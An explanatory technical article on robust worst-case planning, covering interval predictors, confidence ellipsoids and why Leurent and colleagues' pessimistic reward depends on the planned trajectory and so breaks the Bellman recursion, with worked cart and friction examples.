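# Worst-case rewards in robust planning: why they depend on the past, and what that means for dynamic programming

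## What is worst-case planning, and what does dynamic programming need?

Worst-case planning, also called robust planning, is a way of choosing actions for a system whose behaviour is only partly known. A planner is a program that uses a model of the system to predict and compare the results of possible courses of action. An ordinary planner uses one model and picks the course of action with the best predicted result. A worst-case planner uses a range of models, any of which could be true. It scores each course of action under the model that gives it the worst result, then picks the course with the highest score. The method suits machines whose mistakes can do serious harm, such as self-driving cars.

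Dynamic programming is the classical way to compute a best course of action. It works out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* (Leurent, Efimov and Maillard, 2020) describes a worst-case planner that scores each planned step by the lowest reward over all the states the system might then be in. This pessimistic reward depends on the whole planned trajectory, whereas dynamic programming needs rewards that depend only on the present, so the paper uses tree search instead. Whether that switch was necessary depends on what dynamic programming requires and on what "worst case" means for a plan of many steps.

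### States, rewards and returns

The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. Leurent's doctoral thesis *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2020), which covers the same planner, describes a driving scene with four numbers per vehicle: two for position, one for forward speed and one for heading. An action is something the planner can choose at each step. The car in the thesis has five actions (change to the left lane, change to the right lane, speed up, slow down, carry on). The planner chooses one every second, looking about a dozen choices ahead.

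Each step brings a reward, a number that rates the step. In the driving problem the car earns more by going fast and loses by colliding. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount on later rewards, by a factor gamma (γ) below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, give a second justification for discounting, which is that a process may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ, as when a robot can break down.

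A planner can commit in advance to a fixed plan, which is a sequence of actions, or follow a feedback policy, which is a rule that picks each action based on what the planner has observed so far. Boutilier and colleagues note that if the starting state is certain and the model predicts every result exactly, a fixed plan can do as well as any plan that reacts to observations. When the model is uncertain, the best fixed plan may do worse than the best feedback policy.

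### The Markov property and the Bellman recursion

A model has the Markov property if the present state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Once the planner has the present state and action, the earlier ones add nothing:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and Pr is the model's probability of the next state. A reward is Markovian in the same sense if the planner can compute it from the current state and action alone.

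Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov property belongs to the model, not the system itself. For example, a model of a car whose state lists only position lacks the property, because one position does not reveal where the car will be a second later. Two successive positions roughly do, because they reveal the car's speed, so adding speed to the state restores the property. The same is true of rewards. In the survey's running example, an office robot must not let mail sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. For a reward to express that rule, the state must record how long the mail has waited, as well as the robot's location and whether there is mail. Adding such information makes the set of states larger.

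With both properties in place, the planner can solve a long problem one step at a time. Write V(k, s) for the highest expected return obtainable from state s with k moves left, and let V(0, s) be whatever the final state pays. The Bellman recursion, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who published it in 1957, is

V(k, s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(k − 1, s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. In words, the value of a state is the best that any action can achieve when the planner adds that action's immediate reward to the discounted average value of wherever it leads. The planner fills in the values for no moves left, then for one move left, and so on backwards to the start.

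In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, the office robot holds both mail and coffee and has one action left. Delivering the mail always succeeds and is worth 1. Delivering the coffee is worth 3 but succeeds only three times in ten, so its expected value is 0.9, and the robot should deliver the mail. If the robot starts empty-handed with three actions left, it should fetch the coffee first. That leaves time for two delivery attempts and has an expected value of 2.43, against 2.0 for fetching the mail. The robot doesn't have to examine whole sequences of actions to find this out, because the table for two actions left already holds both numbers.

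Dynamic programming can store a single value V(k − 1, s′) for each state s′ only if the rewards still to come don't depend on how the system reached s′. The return must also be a sum of step-by-step rewards, so that the planner can separate the first reward from the rest and be left with a smaller problem of the same kind.

In practice, dynamic programming also requires the planner to list the states, or at least approximate the values between them. In the thesis, the driving state for a dozen vehicles contains up to about fifty numbers. A grid with only ten settings for each of fifty numbers would have 10⁵⁰ cells. The continuous state space is one of two reasons Leurent and colleagues gave for abandoning dynamic programming, and it is unrelated to pessimism.

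### A cart with two moves

A toy problem that can be solved by hand illustrates the recursion. A cart starts at 0 m on a straight track and makes two moves, using either its gears or its wheel for each. A geared move takes it exactly 1 m forward and carries a penalty of 0.2. A wheel move has no penalty and takes it θ (theta) metres forward, where θ is the same for both moves. The cart gets a final reward of 1 if it ends within 0.3 m of the 2 m mark, and 0 otherwise. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

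Suppose the planner knows that θ = 1. The state is the cart's position. The calculation starts at the end, where no moves are left and a position is worth 1 if it is between 1.7 m and 2.3 m and 0 otherwise. The planner then works backward one move at a time.

| Moves left | Position | Geared move | Wheel move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

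From 1 m, either move brings the cart to the mark, and the wheel does so without a penalty, so the value at 1 m is 1. From 0, either move leads to 1 m, where the planner has already found a value of 1, and the wheel again has the lower penalty. The value at 0 is therefore 1, and the best plan is to use the wheel twice.

Trying all four plans would have been just as easy here, but dynamic programming saves work when plans are longer. A ten-move version would have 1,024 plans. If both kinds of move cover exactly 1 m, the cart can be in only one place after each move, so the planner can find the best plan with ten comparisons. This works because the value at 1 m is the same whether the cart got there by gears or wheel, which the planner can't safely assume once θ is unknown.

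### Model bias

The two-wheel plan depends on the assumption that θ equals 1. Control engineers use the term model bias for the problem that arises when a planner treats its model as exact. Leurent illustrates it with a car merging into a busy roundabout. The car earns reward for speed and must avoid collisions. If the planner knows exactly how the other cars will move, its best plan is the fastest route that avoids them, which passes very close to them. With predictions that are wrong by less than half a metre, the same style of driving causes a crash.

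The trouble comes from optimisation as much as from the model. A small prediction error would do little harm to a plan that left extra distance between cars, but maximising speed uses up that distance. Because the reward heavily penalises a collision but not a near miss, a slight change in the other cars' paths can turn the best plan into a terrible one. Leurent objects to adding a penalty for driving too close, because someone would have to tune it for every location and speed of every nearby vehicle, and the result would not carry over to other situations. He would rather keep the reward simple and let a safe distance emerge from the planner's uncertainty about what the other drivers will do.

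Learned models have the same weakness. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner for a simulated robot arm whose learned model predicted that a grasp would pick up a cube even when the gripper had missed it. The planner chose such grasps, and better search could not have helped, because these plans scored highly under the model. Retraining the model on the failed attempts did help. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. But retraining this way requires failures to learn from, which are easy to collect with a simulated arm but not with a car in traffic.

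A better model reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if one policy beats another under the first model but loses to it under the second. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that any two models are exploitable over a sufficiently rich set of policies, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This reversal in ranking may be tiny, and the paper also bounds its size. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can be no larger than about δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities. That is 100δ at γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99, so the bound grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead. The bound is of little use for a system like the cart, because δ measures whether two predictions coincide and ignores how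 far apart they are, so a model that misplaces the cart by a centimetre counts as completely wrong.

### The worst-case objective

Worst-case planning deals with model bias by considering a set of possible models instead of a single one. The designer assumes that the system's equations have the right form but that some of their parameters, θ, are unknown. The uncertainty set, C, contains all the values of θ that the planner considers possible. Leurent and colleagues compute C from observations so that it contains the true θ with a probability the designer chooses, and it shrinks as data come in. An earlier paper, *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Leurent, Blanco and colleagues, 2019), used two kinds of uncertainty set for the roundabout. One was a finite list of the directions each car might take at its next intersection, and the other was a continuous range of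 driving styles.

The worst-case value of a plan is the lowest return it can get over the uncertainty set, and the planner looks for the plan that makes this value as high as possible:

max over plans u of [ min over θ in C of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) ]

In the 2020 paper, the minimum also covers outside disturbances within known bounds. The objective is appealing in practice because it guarantees that the real system will return at least the plan's worst-case value, as long as the true θ lies in C and the disturbances stay within their bounds.

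The order of maximizing over plans and minimizing over models matters. Suppose a car ahead will drift either left or right. Passing it on the left gives a reward of 1 if it drifts right and 0 if it drifts left, and passing on the right gives the reverse. Each plan has a worst-case value of 0, although whichever way the car drifts, one of the plans would have given a reward of 1. A planner that took the minimum first would choose as if it could already see the drift. Leurent and colleagues stress that the worst model enters only after the plan is complete. The minimum also applies to the whole sum of rewards, so a single θ has to account for every step of the trajectory.

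Averaging over the possibilities is less severe than planning for the worst case, but it can hide a rare accident, as a small example from Leurent shows. A car at a roundabout can wait, for a reward of 0, or merge. Suppose merging gives a reward of 1 with probability 99% and ends in an accident, with a reward of −99, with probability 1%. Both choices have an expected reward of 0, so a planner that maximises the average has no reason to prefer either. A worst-case planner waits, because the worst reward is 0 for waiting and −99 for merging.

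Much of machine learning deals with an unknown system by trial and error. With random exploration, the learner takes some actions at random, which on a real road means breaking traffic rules and causing accidents. Optimism is more systematic: the planner picks the most favourable model in the uncertainty set and acts as if it were true. If the model is right, the planner does well, and if it is wrong, the planner learns from the mismatch. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the standard test case in control theory, the total loss of such methods relative to a controller that had the true model from the start grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. This works well when each mistake is small and recoverable, but one of the mistakes may be a collision, which a good long-run average does not undo. Leurent and colleagues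 reject both approaches for systems that must not fail.

They also wanted to allow any bounded reward, because quadratic costs work well for tasks like tracking a set path but poorly for avoiding obstacles. The max-min problem has no explicit solution for such general rewards, so they replaced the inner minimum with the pessimistic reward, which is tractable. They then planned with tree search, which starts from the current state and grows a tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions. Tree search scores each branch by the rewards collected along it, so it doesn't need a list of states, and the rewards can depend on the past.

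## How is the pessimistic reward computed?

Leurent and colleagues introduced the pessimistic reward in 2019 for a planner that already has a range of possible values for θ. At each step of a plan, their method encloses the reachable set (all the states the system could be in at that step) in a box and takes the lowest reward in that box. It then adds up these minima with the usual discount.

The 2020 algorithm keeps this way of scoring plans but learns the range of θ as it goes. Before each action, the planner estimates θ from all its observations so far and calculates how far off the estimate could be. For each plan it considers, it carries that uncertainty forward in time as a state interval, a box with a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. It then scores the plans, takes the first action of the best one it finds and records the result.

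### A linear model with a few unknown numbers

The algorithm assumes that the system follows a linear differential equation:

x′(t) = A(θ) x(t) + B u(t) + D ω(t)

Here x(t) is the list of state variables at time t, and x′(t) is their rate of change. The control input u(t), such as a force, comes from the plan. The disturbance ω(t) can be anything between two known bounds, ω₁(t) and ω₂(t). The designer knows the matrices B and D. The matrix A(θ) describes how the state drives its own change, and the designer knows it except for d numbers, θ₁ to θ_d:

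A(θ) = A + Σ θᵢφᵢ

where A and the φᵢ are known matrices and the sum runs over the d unknowns.

In the simpler of the paper's two experiments, a force pushes a body across a plane against friction, with a different friction coefficient in each direction. The state consists of two positions and two speeds, so A(θ) has 16 entries. Basic mechanics determines 14 of them, so the planner has to learn only the two friction coefficients. The reduction is larger in traffic, where the model of Leurent and colleagues has 5V unknowns for V other vehicles, whereas learning the whole matrix would involve about 16V². For ten vehicles, that is 50 unknowns instead of about 1,600.

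### From observations to a confidence ellipsoid

At each step n the planner observes the state xₙ and a noisy measurement of its rate of change. It subtracts the part it can already explain, Axₙ + Buₙ. What remains, yₙ, depends linearly on θ:

yₙ = Φₙθ + ηₙ

The columns of the matrix Φₙ are φ₁xₙ, φ₂xₙ and so on, and ηₙ combines the measurement noise with the effect of the disturbance. Estimating θ is then an ordinary regression problem. The least-squares estimate θ̂ is the value of θ that minimises

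Σ (yₙ − Φₙθ)ᵀ W (yₙ − Φₙθ) + λ|θ|²

where the sum runs over all observations, ᵀ denotes the transpose and W is the inverse of the noise covariance, so precise measurements count for more. The last term, with a constant λ above 0, keeps the estimate well defined when data are scarce. The solution is

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ ΦₙᵀWyₙ, with G = Σ ΦₙᵀWΦₙ + λI

where I is the identity matrix. G records how much the data have revealed about θ in each direction.

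To bound the error of θ̂, the paper assumes that the noise is independent from step to step and sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with the same covariance. Extending a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, the authors prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ G (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

β = √( 2 ln( √(det G) / (δλ^(d/2)) ) ) + S√(λd)

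Here δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts, det G is the determinant of G, and S is a known limit on the size of each θᵢ. The values of θ that satisfy the inequality form a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, which is the uncertainty set C. The theorem as printed has the term S√(λd) under the square root, but the proof puts it outside. The proof also shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the inequality holds at every step of the run, so the risk of failure does not accumulate over time.

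With one unknown, the ellipsoid is the range θ̂ ± β/√G. Suppose a body's speed x obeys x′ = −θx + u + ω and the controller holds x near 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and λ = 1, S = 2 and δ = 0.1. The planner then knows θ to within about 0.17 after 10 observations and about 0.057 after 100. If the last term of β were under the square root, the figure after 100 observations would be 0.040, a narrower range than the proof supports.

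Each observation in this example adds x²/0.01 to G, which is 100 at x = 1. An observation at x = 0 adds nothing, because a body at rest gives no information about its friction. In a talk on the paper, Leurent and colleagues acknowledge that a pessimistic planner does not explore on purpose, so its uncertainty need not shrink to zero.

The next stage needs a shape with corners, so the planner encloses the ellipsoid in a box. The appendix gives a box whose sides line up with the ellipsoid's axes and whose half-width along each axis is β/√g, where g is the eigenvalue of G for that axis. (The main text prints a different half-width, √(β/g) with the largest eigenvalue, which is too small to enclose the ellipsoid whenever β exceeds 1.) The box has 2^d corners. Because A(θ) is linear in θ, every matrix the planner considers possible is a weighted average of the matrices at the corners:

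A(θ) = A(θ̂) + Σ αᵢΔᵢ

where Δᵢ is the difference between the matrix at corner i and the central one, and the weights αᵢ are at least 0 and sum to 1.

### From the ellipsoid to a state interval

The planner now needs a lower bound ℓ(t) and an upper bound h(t) such that

ℓ(t) ≤ x(t) ≤ h(t)

at every future time, for every θ in C and every allowed disturbance. An interval predictor is a pair of differential equations for these bounds. The planner knows the current state exactly in this paper, so the interval starts with zero width. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Interval Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, a companion paper on keeping a system stable, start from a noisy measurement of the state instead, so their first interval is as wide as the possible measurement error.

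Both papers compare two predictors on a system with a single state variable:

x′ = −θx + ω, with θ between 1 and 2 and ω between −0.05 and 0.05

The system is stable for every allowed θ. Friction pulls x towards zero, and in the long run the disturbance can hold it at most 0.05 from zero.

The simple predictor uses interval arithmetic. It lowers ℓ at the lowest rate of change that any allowed θ, any allowed ω and any x in the current interval could produce, and moves h at the highest. Suppose the interval has come to straddle zero, so that ℓ is negative and h is positive. The lowest rate then occurs at x = h with θ = 2, and the highest at x = ℓ with θ = 2:

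ℓ′ = −2h − 0.05

h′ = −2ℓ + 0.05

Subtracting the first line from the second gives an equation for the width e = h − ℓ:

e′ = 2e + 0.1

The width grows more than sevenfold in each unit of time, although the system is settling down. This happens because each bound moves at a speed calculated for a state at the opposite end of the interval. Friction pushes a state at the lower end up towards zero, but the predictor moves the lower bound down, at the speed of a state at the upper end. *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (Leurent, Efimov and colleagues, 2019) shows this divergence on an almost identical system and introduces a better predictor.

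The improved predictor separates what the planner knows about A(θ) from what it does not. It applies the central matrix A(θ̂) to each bound's own position and makes worst-case assumptions only about the deviations Δᵢ. Write z⁺ for the positive part of a number, max(z, 0), and z⁻ for the size of its negative part, max(−z, 0), and apply both to matrices and vectors entry by entry. Let Δ⁺ be the sum of all the Δᵢ⁺ and Δ⁻ the sum of all the Δᵢ⁻. The predictor is

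ℓ′ = A(θ̂)ℓ − Δ⁺ℓ⁻ − Δ⁻h⁺ + Bu + D⁺ω₁ − D⁻ω₂

h′ = A(θ̂)h + Δ⁺h⁺ + Δ⁻ℓ⁻ + Bu + D⁺ω₂ − D⁻ω₁

In the example, the central value of θ is 1.5 and the two corners deviate by 0.5 either way, so Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are both 0.5. When the interval straddles zero, the central part narrows it at a rate of 1.5e and the deviations widen it at a rate of e. The result is

e′ = −1.5e + e + 0.1 = −0.5e + 0.1

The width therefore stays bounded and settles at 0.2, where the right-hand side is zero. That is twice the range the system can occupy in the long run.

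The improved predictor can still diverge if θ is too uncertain. In the 2019 paper's example, θ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and the disturbance is at most 0.1. With the centre at the midpoint, the narrowing and the widening cancel, leaving e′ = 0.2, so the interval grows without limit at a constant rate. The paper uses the largest θ as the centre instead, and the width settles at 0.4, which is exactly the range the true state can span. The same choice in the first example would give a width of 0.1, which is also exact. The 2020 algorithm takes its centre from the data, so whether its intervals stay bounded depends partly on how far the data have narrowed the ellipsoid.

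### Why the true state stays inside the interval

The improved predictor works only if A(θ̂) is a Metzler matrix, which means that none of its entries off the main diagonal is negative. The proof shows why. Let g = x − ℓ be the gap between the true state and the lower bound, with one entry for each state variable. Subtracting the equation for ℓ from the equation for x gives

g′ = A(θ̂)g + r

where r contains the differences between the actual deviations and disturbances and the worst ones that the predictor allows for. No entry of r is negative as long as x is inside the interval. The gap starts at zero or above. If one of its entries falls to zero, the diagonal entry of A(θ̂) multiplies that zero, and the off-diagonal entries multiply gaps that are at least zero. The entry's rate of change therefore cannot be negative, and the state cannot cross the lower bound. The same argument holds for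 the upper bound.

With a single state variable there are no off-diagonal entries, so the condition always holds. It also holds for the body with friction, because the off-diagonal entries of its matrix are 0 or 1. The driving model does not satisfy it, so the method switches to coordinates in which the matrix is diagonal, runs the predictor, and converts the bounds back by interval arithmetic. The paper suggests that suitable coordinates exist whenever A(θ̂) is diagonalisable, but this is only safe when the eigenvalues are real, which the driving experiment ensures. A two-variable oscillator, for example, has complex eigenvalues, which a 2-by-2 Metzler matrix cannot have.

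### From the interval to a reward and a value

Let ℓₙ(u) and hₙ(u) be the bounds n steps from now under the plan u, and let R(x) be the reward in state x. The pessimistic reward at step n is the lowest reward anywhere in the interval:

pₙ(u) = min R(x) over all x with ℓₙ(u) ≤ x ≤ hₙ(u)

The pessimistic value of the plan is the discounted sum of these rewards:

pessimistic value of u = γp₁(u) + γ²p₂(u) + γ³p₃(u) + …

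The interval at step n results from every action up to then, so the pessimistic reward depends on the past as well as on the current state and action.

The minimum is easier to compute for some rewards than for others. In the friction experiment, the reward is 0 if the body touches an obstacle, and otherwise 1/(1 + distance to the goal). If the box overlaps an obstacle, the lowest reward is 0. Otherwise, it is at the corner farthest from the goal, so the planner only has to check the corners. An irregular reward over dozens of state variables could be much harder to minimise, even if it is bounded.

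The one-variable system shows how much the choice of predictor matters. Suppose x = 1 now, the goal is at zero, and the reward is R(x) = 1/(1 + |x|). The system has no control input, so there is only one plan to score. The table gives the interval and the pessimistic reward from each predictor after one, two and three units of time.

| Time | Simple predictor: interval | Pessimistic reward | Improved predictor: interval | Pessimistic reward |
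|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 to 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −6.70 to 6.75 | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −49.8 to 49.9 | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.14 | 0.88 |

With γ = 0.9, the pessimistic value over the three steps is 0.56 with the simple predictor and 1.96 with the improved one, for the same system and the same uncertainty about θ. Under the simple predictor, a system that is approaching its goal appears as if it might be moving away. A planner that relied on this predictor would have almost no information about which plans are good beyond the first step or two.

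### The lower bound

The pessimistic value is useful because it never overstates what a plan will achieve. Leurent and colleagues prove that, for every plan,

pessimistic value ≤ worst-case value ≤ true value

where the true value is the expected return on the real system. The proof needs only the inclusion of the state in the interval. Fix a plan, and pick any θ in C and any disturbance within its bounds. The resulting state xₙ is inside the interval at step n, so its reward R(xₙ) is at least the lowest reward in the interval, pₙ(u). Multiplying by γⁿ and adding up the steps shows that the return is at least the pessimistic value. This holds for every choice of θ and disturbance, including the worst, which proves the first inequality. The second is the guarantee that any worst-case value carries, provided that the true θ is in C and the real disturbance respects its bounds.

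In the example above, the worst case is θ = 1 with the disturbance at +0.05 throughout, which keeps x as far from zero as possible at every step and gives a return of 1.99. If the real system has θ = 1.5 and no disturbance, the return is 2.23. The three values, 1.96, 1.99 and 2.23, are in the order the theorem requires. The gap between the first two is small here but can be much larger in other problems.

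The argument holds for a reward of any shape, including a discontinuous one, such as when a collision suddenly removes all reward. The paper defines the true value as an average over disturbances, but the proof compares rewards step by step, so the return on any single run is also at least the pessimistic value.

For collisions, the individual pessimistic rewards matter more than their sum. In both of the 2020 experiments, the reward is 0 in a collision and positive otherwise. If every pessimistic reward along a plan is above zero, none of the boxes contains a collision, so the real system cannot collide at any of those steps. A high pessimistic value does not by itself rule out a collision, because high rewards at other steps can make up for a zero. The planner maximises the sum and has no separate rule against collisions, so if every available plan has a box that touches an obstacle, it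 will still choose one of them.

The guarantee also covers only the moments at which the planner calculates rewards, so the system could still collide briefly with an obstacle between two of those moments, or collide after the plan ends. A safe plan can receive a pessimistic reward of zero, because the box may overlap an obstacle only in a corner that the system can never reach.

### What the guarantee depends on

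The theorem relies on the real system being among the cases considered, which depends on several things that the designer has to supply. The first is the structure of the model, meaning the linear equation and the known matrices in it. Leurent and colleagues warn that the guarantees depend on these assumptions, and that wrong ones could lead to "dramatic consequences" in safety-critical settings. In their own driving experiment, the motion of a car is not linear, because it involves sines and cosines of the car's heading. They use a linear approximation around a car that is centred in its lane and pointing along it. Strictly, the theorem then applies to the approximate model and not to the simulated cars.

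The disturbance bounds matter just as much, because a gust of wind stronger than ω₂ allows can push the state out of the interval even when the planner knows θ perfectly. The designer also has to choose the noise covariance and the limit S on the parameters, and underestimating either can make the ellipsoid too small.

The last condition for the guarantee is that C contains the true θ, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper's appendix lists δ = 0.9 for both experiments, which by the paper's own definition guarantees a probability of only 10%. The intended probability is probably 90%, since Leurent's thesis calls δ the confidence level even though it defines the guaranteed probability as 1 − δ.

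This slip affects the stated guarantee more than the planner's behaviour, because β depends on δ only through a logarithm. In the earlier example with 100 observations, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 narrows the range for θ only from ±0.057 to ±0.051. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.01, so if the noise is normal, either range almost certainly contains the true value.

The companion paper assumes hard bounds on all the noise instead of using probabilities. It also assumes data varied enough to identify θ, and it derives an uncertainty set that is certain to contain θ. However, the errors need not average out, because bounded noise could push every measurement in the same direction. The paper's bound on the error of a single estimate does not shrink as data accumulate, so the set gets smaller only because the planner keeps the overlap of all the sets it has computed so far.

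### Testing the model structure

The planner can check part of the first assumption as it runs. Before each observation, it uses the linear model, the current state and control input, and its uncertainty set for A(θ) to find the possible values of the next measured rate of change. It does this by adding every noise value within given limits to every rate of change that the uncertainty set allows. If the measurement falls outside these values, no θ in C is consistent with it, and the planner rejects the structure, meaning the matrices A and φᵢ. The check is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

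Suppose a designer models friction as proportional to speed, x′ = −θx, when it really grows with the square of speed, x′ = −1.5x². At speeds near 1, the two laws give almost the same result. After 100 observations there, the planner narrows θ to between about 1.44 and 1.56, and nothing in the data contradicts the model. At a speed of 2, the model predicts a rate of change between −3.12 and −2.88, plus noise. The real rate is −6, so the planner rejects the model at once.

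The test can refute a structure but cannot confirm one. In the example, the wrong model passed every check at low speed, and the planner found the error only after reaching the speed at which the model's predictions failed. If the planner had scored a plan at speed 2 before then, it would have relied on intervals that did not contain the real state. The test is also weak early on, when the uncertainty set is wide enough to be consistent with almost any measurement.

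The test can also reject a correct model, because the true θ may lie outside C or the noise may exceed its limits. The estimation step allows normally distributed noise, which has no limits, so the designer has to choose a cut-off for the test. A tighter cut-off catches wrong models sooner but rejects more correct ones.

Rejecting structures is most useful when the planner starts with several candidates and plans for all that survive. In the driving experiment, each possible route for a nearby car gives a different structure, because the model describes how the car steers back towards the centre of the lane it is following. As a car approaches an intersection, its motion may be consistent with turning left, turning right or going straight on. Once it begins to turn, its motion contradicts some of these structures, and the planner can stop guarding against the corresponding routes.

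## Why does the pessimistic reward depend on the past?

Leurent and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that the pessimistic reward is not Markovian "since the worst case is assessed over the whole past trajectory". Leurent's thesis adds that if the reward were Markovian, planning with pessimistic rewards would amount to changing the reward function. Dynamic programming still works after an ordinary change of reward, such as a heavier penalty for collisions, because the planner can compute the new reward from the current state and action. To compute the pessimistic reward, the planner also needs the state interval, which the current state and action don't determine.

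### How a plan widens its own interval

The predictor moves its bounds forward from the measured state under the planned controls, so the interval at step n depends on every planned action up to that step. The reachable set inside that interval, as Leurent and colleagues defined it in 2019, also depends on those actions.

This alone does not rule out a Markovian reward. In ordinary planning, too, the state at step n results from all the earlier actions, but the planner can forget them once it has the state. A worst-case planner could do the same if its prediction of the state also fixed the interval around it. The equation for the width of the interval, e = h − ℓ, shows why it does not:

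e′ = A(θ̂)e + |Δ|(h⁺ + ℓ⁻) + |D|(ω₂ − ω₁)

Here |Δ| is Δ⁺ + Δ⁻ and |D| is D⁺ + D⁻. The first term carries forward the existing width, and the last adds the effect of the disturbances. The middle term adds the effect of not knowing θ. Since h⁺ + ℓ⁻ measures how far the interval reaches from zero, this term grows with the size of the states the plan passes through. The control u does not appear because it moves both bounds equally. It affects the width only by steering the system through states where the uncertainty about θ matters more or less.

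Suppose a body's speed obeys x′ = −θx + u, with θ between 0.9 and 1.1 and no disturbance. The body starts at rest. One plan pushes it with a force of 1 for two seconds, and another waits for one second and then pushes with a force of 1.368. At the central value θ = 1, both plans give the body the same speed after two seconds.

| Plan | Predicted speed after 2 s | State interval |
|---|---|---|
| Push for two seconds | 0.865 | 0.802 to 0.927 |
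| Wait, then push harder | 0.865 | 0.827 to 0.902 |

The interval is about 70% wider for the long push. Friction acts only on a moving body, so the uncertainty about θ has no effect during the one second of waiting. If the reward is 1 at speeds up to 0.91 and 0 above that, the pessimistic reward is 0 after the long push and 1 after the short one, at the same step and the same predicted speed. A body with θ = 0.9 would reach a speed of 0.927 under the long push and 0.902 under the short one, so the difference in reward does not come from enclosing the reachable set in a box.

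If the planner knew θ, the middle term of the width equation would vanish, and every sequence of forces would give the same width at the same step. The pessimistic reward would depend only on the predicted state and the step number, so the planner could run the Bellman recursion on those two. In this model, the dependence on the past therefore comes from the unknown parameter, not from the disturbances alone. The exception is when an action switches on a feedback controller instead of applying a fixed force, which the 2020 paper allows. Different controllers correct errors at different speeds, so the choice of action then affects the width even if θ is known.

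In traffic, a plan can make other drivers harder to predict. In the 2019 driving model, a car brakes in proportion to how much faster it is going than the car in front, and the planner is given only a range for that proportion. When the car in front is no slower, the rule applies no braking whatever the proportion is, so there is no added uncertainty. Suppose the proportion is between 0.5 and 1.5 per second, and the planner's car cuts in at 16 m/s ahead of a car doing 20 m/s. By this braking rule alone, the other car will be doing between 16.9 and 18.4 m/s a second later. If the planner's car had stayed in its own lane, the prediction under this rule would have stayed at exactly 20 m/s. The interval for the other car at any later step therefore depends on whether and when the planner's car cut in.

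### The cart with an unknown wheel

The cart from the first section shows how this affects a table of values. As before, it starts at 0 m and makes two moves. Each move is either geared (exactly 1 m, with a penalty of 0.2) or by wheel (θ metres, with no penalty), and the cart earns 1 if it ends between 1.7 m and 2.3 m. This time the planner is given only a range for θ, from 0.8 to 1.2, and a central estimate of 1.

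After one move of either kind, the planner predicts the cart is at 1 m. A geared move certainly puts it there, but a wheel move could leave it anywhere from 0.8 m to 1.2 m.

Suppose the next move is a wheel move in both cases. The cart that started with gears ends between 1.8 m and 2.2 m, where the final reward is always 1. The cart that started with the wheel ends between 1.6 m and 2.4 m, where the lowest final reward is 0. The pessimistic reward is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though the predicted position, the number of moves left and the action are the same. This means that being at 1 m with one move left can't be given a single value.

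With only two moves, the planner can score all four plans directly.

| Plan | Position after one move | Position after two moves | Lowest final reward | Penalties | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geared, geared | 1 m | 2 m | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Geared, wheel | 1 m | 1.8 to 2.2 m | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wheel, geared | 0.8 to 1.2 m | 1.8 to 2.2 m | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wheel, wheel | 0.8 to 1.2 m | 1.6 to 2.4 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

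The planner can guarantee at most 0.8, by using the gears once, in either position. Using the wheel twice, which was the best plan when the planner knew that θ was 1, is now the worst.

In this problem the intervals are exactly the reachable sets, because the possible values of θ put the cart at every point between the bounds and nowhere else. The pessimistic value of each plan therefore equals its worst-case value. A better predictor would not help, because the intervals have no excess width.

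### Where backward induction goes wrong

Suppose the planner runs the Bellman recursion on the predicted position anyway, allowing for the unknown θ one move at a time. It begins with one move left and the cart at exactly 1 m. A wheel move from there ends between 1.8 m and 2.2 m, so the lowest final reward is 1. The planner stores that value and works back to the start.

| Moves left | Predicted position | Geared move | Wheel move | Stored value |
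|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

These are the same numbers the planner found when θ was known. The planner chooses two wheel moves and predicts a return of at least 1, but the worst-case value of that plan is 0. Taking the worst case at every step still overstated the plan's worst-case value, so the stored value is no longer a lower bound on the cart's return.

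The recursion is wrong because it restarts the interval at exactly 1 m, as if someone had measured the cart there. It allows for an error of 0.2 m in the second move but leaves out the 0.2 m from the first. The cart can miss the mark by up to 0.3 m and still earn the reward, so either error alone is harmless, but together they can put the cart 0.4 m off.

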